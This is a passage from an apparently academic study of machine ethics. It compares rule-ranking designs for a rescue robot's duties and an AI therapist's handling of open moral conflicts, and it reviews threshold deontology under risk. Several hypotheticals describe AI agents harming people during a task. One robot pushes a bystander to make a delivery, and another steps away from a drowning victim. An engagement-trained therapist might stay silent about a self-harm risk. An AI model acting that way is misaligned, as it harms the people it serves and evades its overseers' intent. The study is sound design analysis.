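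This is the worst result. A duty that the robot cannot fulfil cancels one that it could easily fulfil, and the robot returns to its delivery without a moral shield. If the delivery route leads over the bridge, the robot may push the person off to deliver the package. Even with nobody on the bridge, the same test would make the robot abandon the victim, because ¬φ_R would be in W and no obligation would be binding.

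A designer can avoid this by removing, before the agent applies the ranking, any rule that no available move can fulfil. Only δ_C would then be left on the occupied bridge, and the robot would not push. The cut-off used in lexicographic learning instead falls back on the best available rescue, so the robot would push. The fulfilment threshold alone does not determine whether the robot should push.

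### Comparing rushing with waiting

The reordering rule can avoid the nearly hopeless result if its premise measures what the drowning person loses when the robot holds back. Replace p with:

p′: some action a that complies with φ_C satisfies max_{a′} Q_R(s, a′) − Q_R(s, a) ≤ η.

This uses the idea of slack from lexicographic learning, but as a reason for changing the ranking. Let η, the largest loss from waiting that still leaves δ_C ranked higher, be 0.10. When the chance of drowning is 0.10, the loss from waiting is 0.076, so δ_C ranks higher and the robot does not push. When the chance is 0.30, the loss is 0.124, so the robot rushes. In the nearly hopeless case, the loss is 0.018, so the robot again does not push. Any η from 0.076 to just under 0.124 gives the same decisions.

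The robot has to compare the chances of rescue by their difference. Using their ratio would bring the problem back, because waiting keeps 90% of the chance of rescue in the calmest river, 70% in the rougher one and only 10% in the hopeless case. A robot that waits only when it can keep at least 80% of the chance would push in both the rougher river and the hopeless case.

If the robot uses a difference, its conduct no longer changes in only one direction as the water gets more dangerous. Under the same approximation as before, it would wait when the chance of drowning is below about 0.15, push when it is between about 0.15 and 0.45, and wait again when it is higher. A step matters most in the middle range, because in calm water the victim will probably still be alive a step later, and in very rough water they will probably drown either way.

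In hopeless cases, slack in the premise of a reordering rule is less dangerous than slack in the definition of rescuing. The ranking matters only when obligations conflict. On an empty bridge they don't, so the rescue obligation δ_R still binds in its strict form, and the robot attempts the rescue however poor the odds.

Horty's theory also allows a reason to be excluded. In an example he takes from Joseph Raz, Colin must decide whether to send his son to a private school. Doing so would weaken support for public education, but Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise removes the concern about public education from his deliberation rather than outweighing it. Horty represents this exclusion with a statement, Out(δ), that stops the rule δ from being triggered.

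A designer could exclude δ_R whenever the best rescue has a return below, say, 0.05. An excluded rule cannot defeat another, so δ_C would bind and the robot would push nobody. But the drowning person would then give the robot no reason to do anything, even if the bridge were empty and nothing else were at stake. The case doesn't support a claim that strong, because a reason can lose to another reason and still count.

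The premise p′ still ignores how likely a collision is to knock someone off. If half of all collisions knock someone off, an η of 0.10 means the robot pushes only if fewer than five people fall in for each additional rescue. A designer could put this trade-off into the premise directly by ranking δ_C higher whenever the gain from rushing is smaller than c times the chance of a fall. With c at 0.2, the robot would make the same choices as with an η of 0.10, and it would adjust them if the chance of a fall changed.

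It would also make the same choices between rushing and waiting as a reward-maximising agent with a penalty of 1 for a lost rescue and 0.2 for a fall. Horty's logic doesn't limit what can be calculated in a premise, so the ranking can end up recording the result of a weighted sum. Someone who adopted reasons to avoid an exchange rate between pushes and rescues would have to exclude premises that contain such calculations.

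### A duty that stops binding

The devices also differ in what binds the robot, even when both permit it to wait. Both φ_C and φ_R bind it under the fulfilment threshold, but under the reordering rule the proper scenario is {δ_C, δ_p}, so φ_R does not bind it while p is true.

The premise p guarantees that the robot has a safe move that keeps the rescue promising, but nothing makes the robot take it. When only constraints apply, the delivery network still controls the robot. Dargasz describes this effect in an example without a ranking, where the robot happens to choose δ_C, steps left to get closer to its delivery address, and thereby violates φ_R. The reordering rule can produce the same result by design.

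On the original map this may do little harm. The delivery route also crosses the bridge, so waiting there serves the delivery too. Once the bridge clears, the obligations no longer conflict and δ_R binds again. The difference matters if the person on the bridge never leaves.

With a single bridge, neither the fulfilment threshold nor the reordering rule works well for such a person in its current form. The estimated return for waiting always assumes a push on the next step, so a robot with a fulfilment threshold can keep waiting until the victim drowns. Under the reordering rule, the same estimate keeps δ_C ranked highest each time the robot stands in front of the person, and the victim also drowns.

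Using a second rescue network to estimate the value of waiting fixes this part of the problem, provided that network has learned under the moral shield and so never pushes. Such training made a large difference in Dargasz's experiments with the delivery network, where a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. A network trained without the shield kept trying to enter the blocked bridge once the shield was on and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes, whereas a network trained with the shield used the other bridge and delivered in every episode.

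If the second network has learned that the person on the only bridge never leaves, it assigns waiting a return of 0. This makes p false, and the robot rushes under the reordering rule. It also rushes under the fulfilment threshold, because waiting no longer counts as rescuing.

Now add a second bridge, which is free but further away, and keep the drowning chance at 0.10. Pushing past still has a return of 0.761. If the free bridge takes four extra steps, its return is 0.761 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.50. That is above τ, so the step towards the free bridge makes p true. Suppose also that the package has to go to an address on the northern shore, in the opposite direction.

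Under the reordering rule, δ_C prevails, the delivery network takes over, and the robot steps away from the free bridge. Nobody is directly in front of the robot any more. The fastest rescue now begins with a step back towards the occupied bridge, and because that step touches nobody, the obligations no longer conflict. δ_R binds again, and the robot returns to where it started. Although a free bridge is open the whole time, the robot moves back and forth between the two fields until the victim drowns.

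Under the fulfilment threshold, φ_R still binds. A robot that chooses the best move for the rescue among those that satisfy both duties heads for the free bridge and saves the victim about half the time.

The robot needs that rule for choosing moves because Dargasz's algorithm, left unchanged, would execute the original rescue policy whenever φ_R binds, and that policy selects the push. She proves that the algorithm's move always complies with the robot's other binding obligations, but the proof relies on the strict duty, under which only one move counts as rescuing. Once several moves count, the detour can make φ_C and φ_R compatible while the rescue policy still selects the push. The robot would then violate a duty it had just determined to be binding.

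The reordering rule needs a different repair. A designer could add a default rule that obliges the robot, while someone is drowning and p is true, to take a move whose return for the rescue exceeds τ. This obligation is compatible with φ_C, so both would bind. A robot that picks the best move for the rescue among those that satisfy both would head for the free bridge. But the added obligation is the same as the relaxed duty to rescue. The reordering rule decides whether the robot may push, and the relaxed duty is needed to keep it trying to save the person in the water.

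## Keeping the ranking fixed by changing the reasons or leaving conflicts open

Near the end of her thesis, Dargasz suggests that if the robot needs a relaxed duty to rescue anyway, a designer could start from that duty and leave the ranking unchanged. The designer could instead set the fulfilment threshold so low that the robot only has to reach people before they drown, but if people want that norm, she argues, it would be simpler to write it into the obligation.

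### Rescuing before the person drowns

Let φ_T be the obligation to pull a person out of the water before they drown, and let δ_T be the default rule from the fact that someone is drowning to φ_T. The robot can comply with the strict duty φ_R only by starting the fastest rescue, whereas any move that leaves enough time to rescue the person complies with φ_T.

Suppose the robot stands directly north of the person on the bridge, needs four steps for the rescue if it pushes past, and has twelve steps before the victim drowns. It can stand idle for eight steps and still finish in time. During those steps it can meet both φ_T and φ_C, so it waits. If the person is still in the way after eight steps, the robot can reach the victim in time only by pushing. The obligations then conflict, and the fixed order δ_C < δ_T makes the robot push.

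The ranking therefore takes effect only in an emergency. The deadline also prevents the endless waiting that a fulfilment threshold allows, because every idle step uses up some of the remaining time. But the robot would no longer be able to pull out the person it has pushed first, because after waiting until the last possible step it has no time for that.

The robot also has to know how much time is left, which the agent in the experiments cannot see. Dargasz claims only that the new duty would let an agent recognise "in principle" that it has time to wait. In a river where people may drown at any step, even a visible clock would not be enough, because no move guarantees a rescue. Complying with φ_T would therefore have to require a minimum probability, which is the fulfilment threshold again, since no move would comply if certainty were required and nearly every move would comply if a possibility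 were enough.

### What the restated duty leaves out

Under φ_T, an early rescue is no better than a late one. If the bridge is empty and 12 steps remain, a robot four steps from the victim could first spend eight steps on its delivery while the person struggles to stay afloat. Dargasz considers this a real loss, since rescuing people sooner is morally better than later.

The restated duty also fails to require the robot to help someone who is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, as happens on one of her maps. If the premise of δ_T is that someone is drowning, nothing triggers the rule. If the premise is only that someone is in the water, the robot complies with φ_T by doing nothing, because the person will not drown.

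Dargasz identifies a further obligation here, to pull the person out eventually. Computer scientists call this a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happen, whereas a safety property requires that something bad never happen. A liveness property would have little effect on this agent, because its compliance test covers only the next action. If the person cannot drown, a single idle step never makes an eventual rescue impossible, so the robot could put off the rescue at every step without breaching the duty.

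Her suggestion is to keep both rescue rules and rank them on either side of the rule against pushing: δ_R < δ_C < δ_T. Suppose δ_R applies to anyone in the water and δ_T only to someone who is drowning. Horty's definitions then give these results:

| Situation | Proper scenario | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Drowning, bridge blocked, time to wait | {δ_C, δ_T} | Waits |
| Drowning, bridge blocked, no time to wait | {δ_T} | Pushes past |
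| Stuck but not drowning, bridge blocked | {δ_C} | Does not push |
| Drowning, bridge empty | {δ_R, δ_T} | Takes the fastest route |

The order is the same in every row, and an early rescue again carries some weight, though not enough to justify a push. In the second row, δ_R does not bind even though the robot hurries, because δ_C defeats it. A rule only has to be triggered to defeat another, and δ_C is triggered even though δ_T defeats it. This causes no problem, since pushing past is the only way to arrive in time.

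The order also does better than the reordering rules in the nearly hopeless case, where no move reaches a minimum probability of 0.35 and so none complies with φ_T. If the agent first removes any rule it cannot fulfil, only δ_C and δ_R are left. δ_C ranks higher, so the robot does not push, but on an empty bridge it would still attempt the rescue.

The order does not solve the problem of the free bridge further away. Once the robot sets off towards that bridge, δ_R binds again, as it does under the reordering rule, and the robot turns back. If it can see the deadline, it goes back and forth until the detour would take too long, then pushes someone even though a free bridge was open throughout. Comparing whole sequences of actions instead of next moves would prevent this, because the fastest rescue includes a push and would conflict with φ_C from the start.

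There is also a moral objection to putting δ_T on top. Both φ_T and φ_C now require a safety property, φ_T that nobody drowns and φ_C that the robot pushes nobody off the bridge. People could drown even if the robot were not there, whereas only the robot can violate φ_C. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, it is worse to do harm than to allow it, even if the results are the same. Dargasz notes that philosophers dispute the doctrine and does not take a side. Someone who accepts it has a reason to rank δ_C above δ_T, and the robot would then wait even if the victim drowned.

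### Putting the outcome into the premise

A designer can also keep the strict duty to rescue and split the rule against pushing. Recall that p is true when some move that pushes nobody still has an expected return above τ for the rescue. The two versions of the rule are:

δ_C⁺: B ∧ p → φ_C

δ_C⁻: B ∧ ¬p → φ_C

The fixed order is δ_C⁻ < δ_R < δ_C⁺. In the hard case, someone is drowning and the bridge is blocked. If p is true, the facts trigger δ_C⁺ and δ_R. Because δ_C⁺ ranks higher, it defeats δ_R, so the only proper scenario is {δ_C⁺} and the robot must not push. If p is false, the facts trigger δ_C⁻ and δ_R, and the only proper scenario is {δ_R}. The fixed order therefore gives the same verdicts as the reordering rules.

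The two designs differ if the robot's background information contains neither p nor ¬p. With reordering rules, δ_C and δ_R are unranked, so the robot chooses at random. With the split rules, neither version of the rule against pushing is triggered, because the logic does not combine "B and p, or B and not p" into a reason. Only δ_R is left, so the robot pushes. Worse, if somebody is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, the robot has no duty and may push them off to deliver a package.

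The designer can close this gap by keeping the original rule and adding only the exception, which gives the ranking δ_C < δ_R < δ_C⁺. If p is true, δ_C⁺ still defeats δ_R. If p is false or unknown, δ_R prevails in a conflict, and δ_C protects the person on the bridge when there is no conflict.

An agent could learn this version through Baum and colleagues' published update procedure, provided that p is among the facts a judge can cite. Suppose the agent has already learned δ_C < δ_R and pushes someone when it has minutes to spare. The judge objects that it should not have pushed, because someone was on the bridge and there was time to wait. The agent adds δ_C⁺ and ranks it above δ_R, the rule it acted on. The judge who decides each case on its details can therefore teach this agent without contradiction, although the same judge left the original agent with contradictory priorities. The procedure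 could not teach the agent reordering rules.

### How many rules it takes

As in the bridge example, a designer can replace a ranking with a fixed one whenever the original ranking depends only on facts in the background information. For each possible combination of the relevant facts, the designer writes a separate copy of every rule, adds the combination to its premise, and puts the copies in the right order for that combination. Copies for different combinations are never triggered together, so their order relative to each other does not matter.

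The drawback is that the number of rules grows quickly. With k true-or-false conditions, there are 2^k combinations, so n rules become n · 2^k copies. For the two bridge rules, three conditions (say, time to wait, a dangerous fall and a lifeguard nearby) give 16 copies, and ten conditions give 2,048. The agent can discard all copies that the current facts do not trigger, so it would not have to test every subset of the copies. The judge has the harder job, because what the agent learns about one combination does not carry over to the next.

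Reordering rules save some of this work, since one rule can rearrange several others at once. But if the right order varies irregularly with the facts, this design also needs up to one rule for each combination of facts. In both designs, exceptions take less work than full copies as long as most conditions make no difference in most cases.

### What remains of the dispute

If a fixed ranking can reproduce any ranking that varies with the facts, a dispute between the two cannot be about what the robot does. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a way to understand such a dispute by representing a moral theory with two parameters. The first specifies which properties of the options matter in each context, and the second specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. The context changes which properties matter, while the weighing stays the same. Dietrich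 and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, similarly explain a person's preferences by their motivating reasons and a "weighing relation" between combinations of those reasons. Because the relation compares sets, three small favours together can outweigh a promise, which Horty's comparison of single rules does not allow.

They borrow an example from Amartya Sen, in which it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake at a dinner party. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, a guest may politely take the medium one. If the big piece has gone, the medium piece is the biggest on offer, and the guest should take the small one. No fixed ranking of the pieces fits both cases, since the small piece would have to rank above the medium one in the second case but not in the first. A fixed rule against taking the biggest piece on offer fits both. Similarly, in the bridge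 case, no fixed ranking of pushing and waiting suits both a calm and a dangerous river, but a fixed ranking of suitably described reasons does.

Dietrich and List warn against taking such redescription too far. If the description of an option includes the entire context, no option ever occurs twice, and every set of verdicts fits some ranking. It also becomes pointless to ask whether something permissible here would be permissible elsewhere. The full set of rule copies has this defect, so a designer can call its ranking fixed even though the ranking rules out no verdicts.

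A fixed ranking therefore restricts an agent only if the designer also restricts what may appear in the premises. Someone who wants expected outcomes to have no influence on moral priority has to exclude p from both the premises and the priority rules. Someone who wants outcomes to count can still use a fixed ranking.

What the agent treats as its reason still differs. Dietrich and List point out that different moral theories can share the same deontic content, meaning the same verdicts about which actions are permissible. They compare this to scientific theories that fit the same observations but explain them differently. The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks little is at stake in such cases. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about reasons should disagree, because a moral theory also has to explain why an act is right.

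With reordering rules, the reason not to push is that someone is on the bridge, and the available time gives this reason priority. The exception δ_C⁺ instead makes the available time part of the reason. The first description seems more accurate, because the person on the bridge has the same claim not to be pushed whether or not there is time. The exception also makes the agent count that person twice, through both δ_C and δ_C⁺. This is harmless in a logic that compares rules one by one, but it would distort the result if a designer gave the reasons weights and added them up.

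### Guard formulas for changing contexts

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, built a system that keeps the context separate from the rest of the agent's moral information. Each context has a guard formula, which is true when the agent is in that context, and an update function, which changes the agent's ethical encoding (such as its utilities or duties). In their simplest example, a smart home decides whether to switch off a light. Having the light off is worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night. Switching off the light therefore scores −9 in the evening and 1 at night, so the system leaves it on until people go to bed.

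On the bridge, p could be the guard formula for an update that puts δ_C above δ_R. This would work much like a reordering rule, except in how clashes are handled. Horty's logic allows two rules to give opposite rankings, and then either ranks one rule above the other or produces two proper scenarios. Dennis and colleagues require that contexts which can occur together never assign different values to the same item. At every cycle, their implemented agent returns to a default model and applies the updates of all current contexts. Because the contexts are consistent, the order of the updates doesn't matter. The designers have to find and remove clashes beforehand, and Dennis and colleagues leave the handling of conflicting contexts to further research.

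Because of this separation, designers can verify the agent by model checking, in which a program searches all possible runs of a system for one that violates a required property. Dennis and colleagues checked their smart home in every combination and sequence of contexts and proved that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. A designer could use the same technique to check that the bridge robot never chooses to push while it believes p. But the check would treat p as simply true or false, so the proof would hold even if the rescue network's assessment of the river were badly wrong.

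One version of the smart-home agent follows Kant's principle that nobody may be treated merely as a means. When the children are noisy, the agent may switch on their games console so that a parent can wrap their presents, because the children benefit from the presents, but it may not do so just to let the parent watch television. The principle only forbids actions, so on an ordinary evening with quiet children it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore let a utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions by their expected outcomes, which leaves the principle itself unchanged.

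### Leaving a conflict open

Jahn and colleagues use a similar division of labour for conflicts between reasons. Their AI therapist starts with one rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the privacy rule prevents the therapist from alerting anyone, and the therapist does nothing. A human overseer objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk. The therapist then adds a third rule, to report foreseeable risks, and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that had applied.

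The open conflict arises when the patient repeats the message and asks the therapist not to intervene. Since there is no ranking between his wish and the duty to report, the decision module, which contains the original AI agent, makes the choice. Its choice may depend on the danger, the chances of an intervention, and what would best serve its own objective. In the worked example, it calls for help because this fits its aim of providing good therapy.

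Whether to override a suicidal patient's wish is a moral choice, but the inspectable part of the system does not make it in this case. Jahn and colleagues object to designs that merge moral and practical considerations in one opaque policy, because nobody can then see or contest the grounds of a decision. Their own design has the same weakness for this patient. A final component, the guard, would block a call to a number that is not an emergency line, but it allows both intervening and staying silent because the moral module has permitted both.

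The weakness matters most if the agent's objective is unrelated to the conflict. Suppose a company had trained the therapist to keep patients in conversation for as long as possible. Respecting the patient's wish might then score higher, and no rule would prevent the therapist from doing so. A bridge robot with an open conflict would also be free to choose either duty. If its delivery address were on the northern shore, it could choose the duty not to push and step away from the bridge, even when the victim had seconds left.

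An open conflict is easier to defend if the people in charge have considered it and accept either choice. But a missing priority can also mean that nobody has thought about the case, as with the therapist, whose overseer had only seen reporting compete with privacy. The ranking looks the same either way, so a designer could record which pairs of rules people have deliberately left unranked, and have the agent ask for guidance about any other unranked pairs when there is time.

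The conflict may not stay open, either. If the therapist respects the patient's wish and the overseer objects, the update ranks reporting above respecting wishes in general. From then on, the therapist must report any risk that counts as foreseeable, however unlikely an intervention is to help, and its estimates no longer affect the choice. To keep those estimates relevant, the overseer would have to put them into a premise.

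Expected outcomes can settle open conflicts without making the choice opaque. The utilitarian reasoner of Dennis and colleagues uses utilities that people can read and check. A robot could choose between unranked duties by a published criterion, such as the smallest expected loss of life, and leave the robot's delivery out of the calculation. But once the criterion is explicit, it has the same effect as a reordering rule.

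No experiment yet shows how an agent would use this discretion. As evidence that their approach is feasible, Jahn and colleagues cite two programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, rbama for reinforcement learning and guardiance for language models. They report no results from either program for conflicts like the patient's. They are developing a full implementation and plan to test how much performance it loses, how reliable it is, and how well it takes advice from real human overseers.

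## Strict priority and thresholds under risk in moral philosophy

Philosophers debated strict priorities among reasons long before machine ethics existed. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, uses "lexical priority" for views on which one kind of reason takes precedence over another no matter how much the other would achieve. Kant thought one must keep a promise however bad the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe thought one must never knowingly punish a person for a crime they did not commit. The bridge agent's fixed ranking has the same structure, because δ_R defeats δ_C whenever they conflict, however many people are on the bridge and however little time a push would save.

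### When the stakes are catastrophic

The standard objection to lexical priority is that it permits catastrophe. If δ_C ranks highest, the robot will let fifty passengers of a capsized ferry drown rather than knock one person off the bridge. Under the order used in the experiments, it would push a whole school class into the river to reach one swimmer a step sooner. Reversing the order does not solve the problem, because neither order depends on how many people are involved.

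An absolutist can accept such results and say that some acts are wrong no matter what they would prevent. Few philosophers are comfortable with this. Huemer counts Robert Nozick among the absolutists because Nozick seems to have held that violating a person's rights against coercion is always wrong. But Huemer adds that Nozick nearly retracts this in a footnote, where he leaves open whether one may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

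Threshold deontology keeps moral constraints but allows people to violate them to prevent a catastrophe. Michael Moore, its best-known defender, developed it in his writing on torture. On his view, the ban on torturing an innocent person holds even when torture would do more good than harm, but gives way once enough is at stake. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a wider family of such views as "moderate deontology", which permits violations in extreme cases if they do a sufficiently large amount of good. For example, if the threshold is 1,000 lives, a violation that saves 999 is still forbidden.

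The reordering rule, which ranks not pushing above the rescue as long as some safe move has an expected return above τ, has a similar form. In both, a constraint holds on one side of a number and gives way on the other. But τ applies to the prospects of the rescue, whereas Moore's threshold applies to the size of the harm averted. Suppose that the robot saves either everyone in the water or nobody, that there is no discounting, and that a threshold deontologist would allow a push if it saved at least ten more lives on average. (The figures are invented.)

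| People in the water | Chance of rescue if the robot rushes | Chance if it waits | Extra lives expected from rushing | Threshold of ten lives | Reordering rule, τ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.1 | waits | pushes |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 30 | pushes | waits |

The verdicts are opposite in both rows. The reordering rule ignores the difference between one victim and a hundred because the reward for getting everyone out of the water is 1 in either case. A designer could express threshold deontology in Horty's notation by replacing the rule's premise with a test of whether the expected number of lives lost by waiting exceeds some large number.

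### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) criticizes threshold deontology because its thresholds seem arbitrary. If the ban on torture gives way at 1,000 lives, a threshold deontologist has to explain why it doesn't give way at 900 or 2,000 instead. The innocent person has the same claim not to be tortured in each case, and it is hard to name anything that changes at exactly one of these numbers.

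Alexander also argued that any threshold yields odd verdicts in cases close to it. Suppose that 999 people are in danger and that killing one innocent person would save them. A threshold of 1,000 forbids the killing. But if someone first puts one more person in danger, the killing becomes permissible and would save all 1,000. If a robot has a threshold of ten lives and nine people are in the water, it could gain the same kind of permission by failing to warn a tenth person who is about to fall in.

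The reordering rule has a similar loophole if the robot can see how long the victim has left. The robot can delay until waiting for the bridge to clear would take too long but a push would still get it there in time. The premise then puts the rescue first. A designer could close the loophole by having the premise disregard delays that the robot caused, but the victim would then suffer for the robot's delay.

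Anthony Ellis connected the problem of arbitrary thresholds with incommensurability in *Deontology, Incommensurability and the Arbitrary* (1992). If a duty not to kill and a number of lives saved have no common measure, nothing determines how many lives are enough to override the duty. If they do have a common measure, the threshold is the number at which they balance, but then it is puzzling that smaller numbers of lives should count for nothing.

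The best reply is to accept that the constraint and lives can be weighed on a common measure, but deny that numbers of lives below the threshold count for nothing. The constraint then has a finite but very large weight, equal to, say, 1,000 lives. Nine hundred lives count against it but do not outweigh it. The location of the threshold is therefore no more arbitrary than any other judgement of how much one thing matters compared with another.

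This also removes the incentive to endanger an extra person. The measure assigns killing one person a badness of 1,000 and letting 999 people die a badness of 999, so doing nothing is slightly better. Endangering one more person and then killing to save all 1,000 still has a badness of 1,000, so an agent that compares whole plans gains nothing by it. An agent that looks only at the next move could still go wrong, because once the extra person is in danger, killing and doing nothing are equally bad.

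The constraint may not have a precise weight. Two lives are clearly too few to justify torture, and a million may clearly be enough, without an exact number at which the answer changes. A robot still needs an exact number, which its designer can pick from the range that people find defensible, as legislators do with speed limits, without claiming a deep moral difference between 999 and 1,000 lives. However, a constraint with a finite weight resembles one of Ross's duties more than a strict priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives a reason to expect this outcome, which is that priority rules are unlikely to cover every contingency.

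### Reasons that only probably apply

A threshold for the number of lives at stake does not determine what to do when an act only might violate the constraint. According to Lee-Stronach, Nozick discussed this problem for theories of natural rights in 1974. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised it as an objection to absolutism in 2006 and later extended it to moderate deontology. The problem arises for any rule that gives a reason strict priority, whether that reason counts for or against an act.

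One option is to let the top-ranked reason apply at any probability above zero, but then it overrides all the others. Huemer points out that almost any act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything.

The bridge robot would be almost as restricted if it had to avoid every positive risk of pushing someone. Dargasz lists the risks estimated by the network meant to prevent pushes. In one state, where the robot stands directly north of a person, the estimates are 99.7% for stepping down, 1.2% for stepping back up and 1.0% for standing idle. The robot could only step left, because the network estimates the risk of that move at −2.3%, an impossible value.

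A top-ranked duty to act can also override every other consideration. Huemer's example is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods can make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If any chance of producing a masterpiece had this priority, all charitable donations should go to art schools and none to poor people whose lives are barely worth living. Similarly, if δ_R applied whenever there was any chance that someone was drowning, every ripple would be a reason to drop the package, and the robot would search the river for ever.

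Another option is to let the reason apply only when it is certain, but then it almost never applies. A robot with this rule could walk into the person in front of it, because a 99.7% risk is not certainty.

That leaves a probability limit somewhere in between. Examples are the guarding network's safety limit of 0.8 and the probability at which a camera system reports a drowning person. Criminal courts also use such a limit, since they convict people whose guilt is very probable but not certain.

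### Small risks that add up

Jackson and Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that a limit on risk can permit each of several acts but forbid them together. Their main example is a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. An absolutist who forbids killing innocent people might allow the shot if the skier is very probably guilty. With two skiers and two groups of victims, each shot can be within the limit while the chance of killing at least one innocent skier exceeds it.

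To see how quickly this happens, suppose that the limit is 5% and that each crossing of the bridge has an independent 4% risk of knocking someone off. If q is the risk per crossing, the risk of at least one push in n crossings is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

One crossing has a 4% risk, which is within the limit. Two have a combined risk of 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, and twenty have a risk of about 56%. The robot may make all twenty if the limit applies to each crossing, but not if it applies to the whole series.

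An agent that checks each step separately will never detect the problem, because every check gives the same 4%. The bridge agent's moral shield checks steps this way. In the random version of the bridge, a retrained shield would let the robot walk into people at a 50% risk of knocking them off. If a collision that doesn't knock the person off leaves both where they were, the robot can try again, and the combined risk over three attempts is 87.5%.

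Huemer calls the underlying principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, it should be right to do both. Suppose a bomb disposal expert can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but would set it off by cutting both. Her case does not violate the principle, because cutting either wire is right only if she leaves the other alone. The robot's crossings do not interact like this, since an earlier crossing does not make a later one more dangerous.

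The same happens in reverse with a top-ranked duty to act. Suppose the robot must search the river if there is at least a 5% chance that someone is drowning, and it has a 4% chance of finding someone at each of two places. Neither place meets the threshold on its own, but the chance of finding someone in at least one of them is 7.8%, so the robot must search both if it considers them together. This version matters more for the agent in the experiments because its top-ranked reason is to rescue.

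Keeping a running total would prevent the risks from building up unnoticed, but it would make later decisions depend oddly on earlier ones. After one crossing at 4%, the robot can accept a further risk of only about 1% before the total passes 5%. From then on it would have to refuse almost every crossing, including one to reach a drowning person, because of a delivery it made that morning. Huemer describes the same effect in court. A jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95%.

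If the total covers all agents rather than one, each conviction raises the standard of proof for everyone else. Huemer imagines convicting only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, which is 1 in 20,000 for a limit of 5%. Even so, if every conviction carried this risk, the total would exceed 5% after about 1,026 convictions, and a large country could not have working courts. An operator with a thousand robots on a thousand bridges would face the same choice between a limit for each robot and a limit for the fleet.

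Patrick Hawley proposed that an absolutist should first remove every option whose risk is above the limit and then choose the best of the rest. Lee-Stronach replies with a case in which no options are left. A doctor has to treat thirty patients, each of whom has a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance of responding well to drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient. The chance that A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, about 4%, so giving everyone A has about a 96% chance of harming somebody, which is above the example's 95% limit. Giving everyone B is riskier still, and a second rule forbids giving any patient the drug more likely to harm them. Every treatment is therefore forbidden, including drug A for everyone, which is plainly what the doctor should choose.

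In a separate article, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the problem is general among theories that forbid an act because of its own features, whatever the alternatives are. No such theory can do all four of these things: give a verdict on every morally relevant act, permit some acts that might violate a constraint, forbid some acts that are not certain to violate one, and give the same verdict on morally equivalent acts. To do the second and third, a theory needs a fixed limit on risk. Permissible risks can then add up to a forbidden one, so the verdict depends on whether one describes the acts singly or as a series.

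### A separate limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the limit by asking who could object to a risk. They argue that if a constraint exists because an individual is entitled to object to certain treatment, the limit should apply to each individual's risk separately. If two skiers each have a 4% chance of being innocent, each can object only to a 4% risk of being wrongfully killed. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, but neither skier faces that combined risk, so neither can object to it. Shooting both is therefore permissible if each shot is permissible on its own.

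At the bridge, the robot would have to keep a separate risk total for each person. It would be permitted to cross twenty times past twenty different people, at a 4% risk to each, but crossing twenty times past the same angler would expose him to a 56% risk. The agent's label B shows only that someone is on the bridge, so the robot would first have to learn to tell people apart.

Huemer accepts that this is some progress, since risks to different people are more common than repeated risks to one person. But the angler's case shows that the paradox can still arise. Lee-Stronach makes the same point with one patient who needs three treatments. Each treatment is within the limit, but the full course exceeds it.

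Huemer mainly objects that a limit on each person's risk of wrongful death can favour far worse acts. In his example, the limit is 10%, and a soldier fighting a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it takes.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Innocent deaths expected | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | no |
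| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | yes |

The rule forbids the first tactic and allows the soldier to destroy a city. A robot with a limit of 5% per person could likewise push someone off the bridge for certain, as long as it picked its victim at random from 25 people. One could add a limit on the expected number of victims, but no individual can object to that number on their own behalf, so this limit needs a different justification from the one Aboodi and colleagues give.

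### Expected value without a fixed limit

Other defenders keep the priority but change how it handles probabilities. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, consider the view that one should save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. They argue that orthodox expected utility theory, in which one multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results, can accommodate this view under risk.

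One way to do so is to put an upper bound on the value of preventing headaches. Suppose that preventing more headaches is always better, but that the total value never reaches 5% of the value of saving a life. Saving a life for certain then beats preventing any number of headaches, and so does a 6% chance of saving one. A 4% chance can lose if the headaches are numerous enough. The limit on risk follows from the values, without a separate rule.

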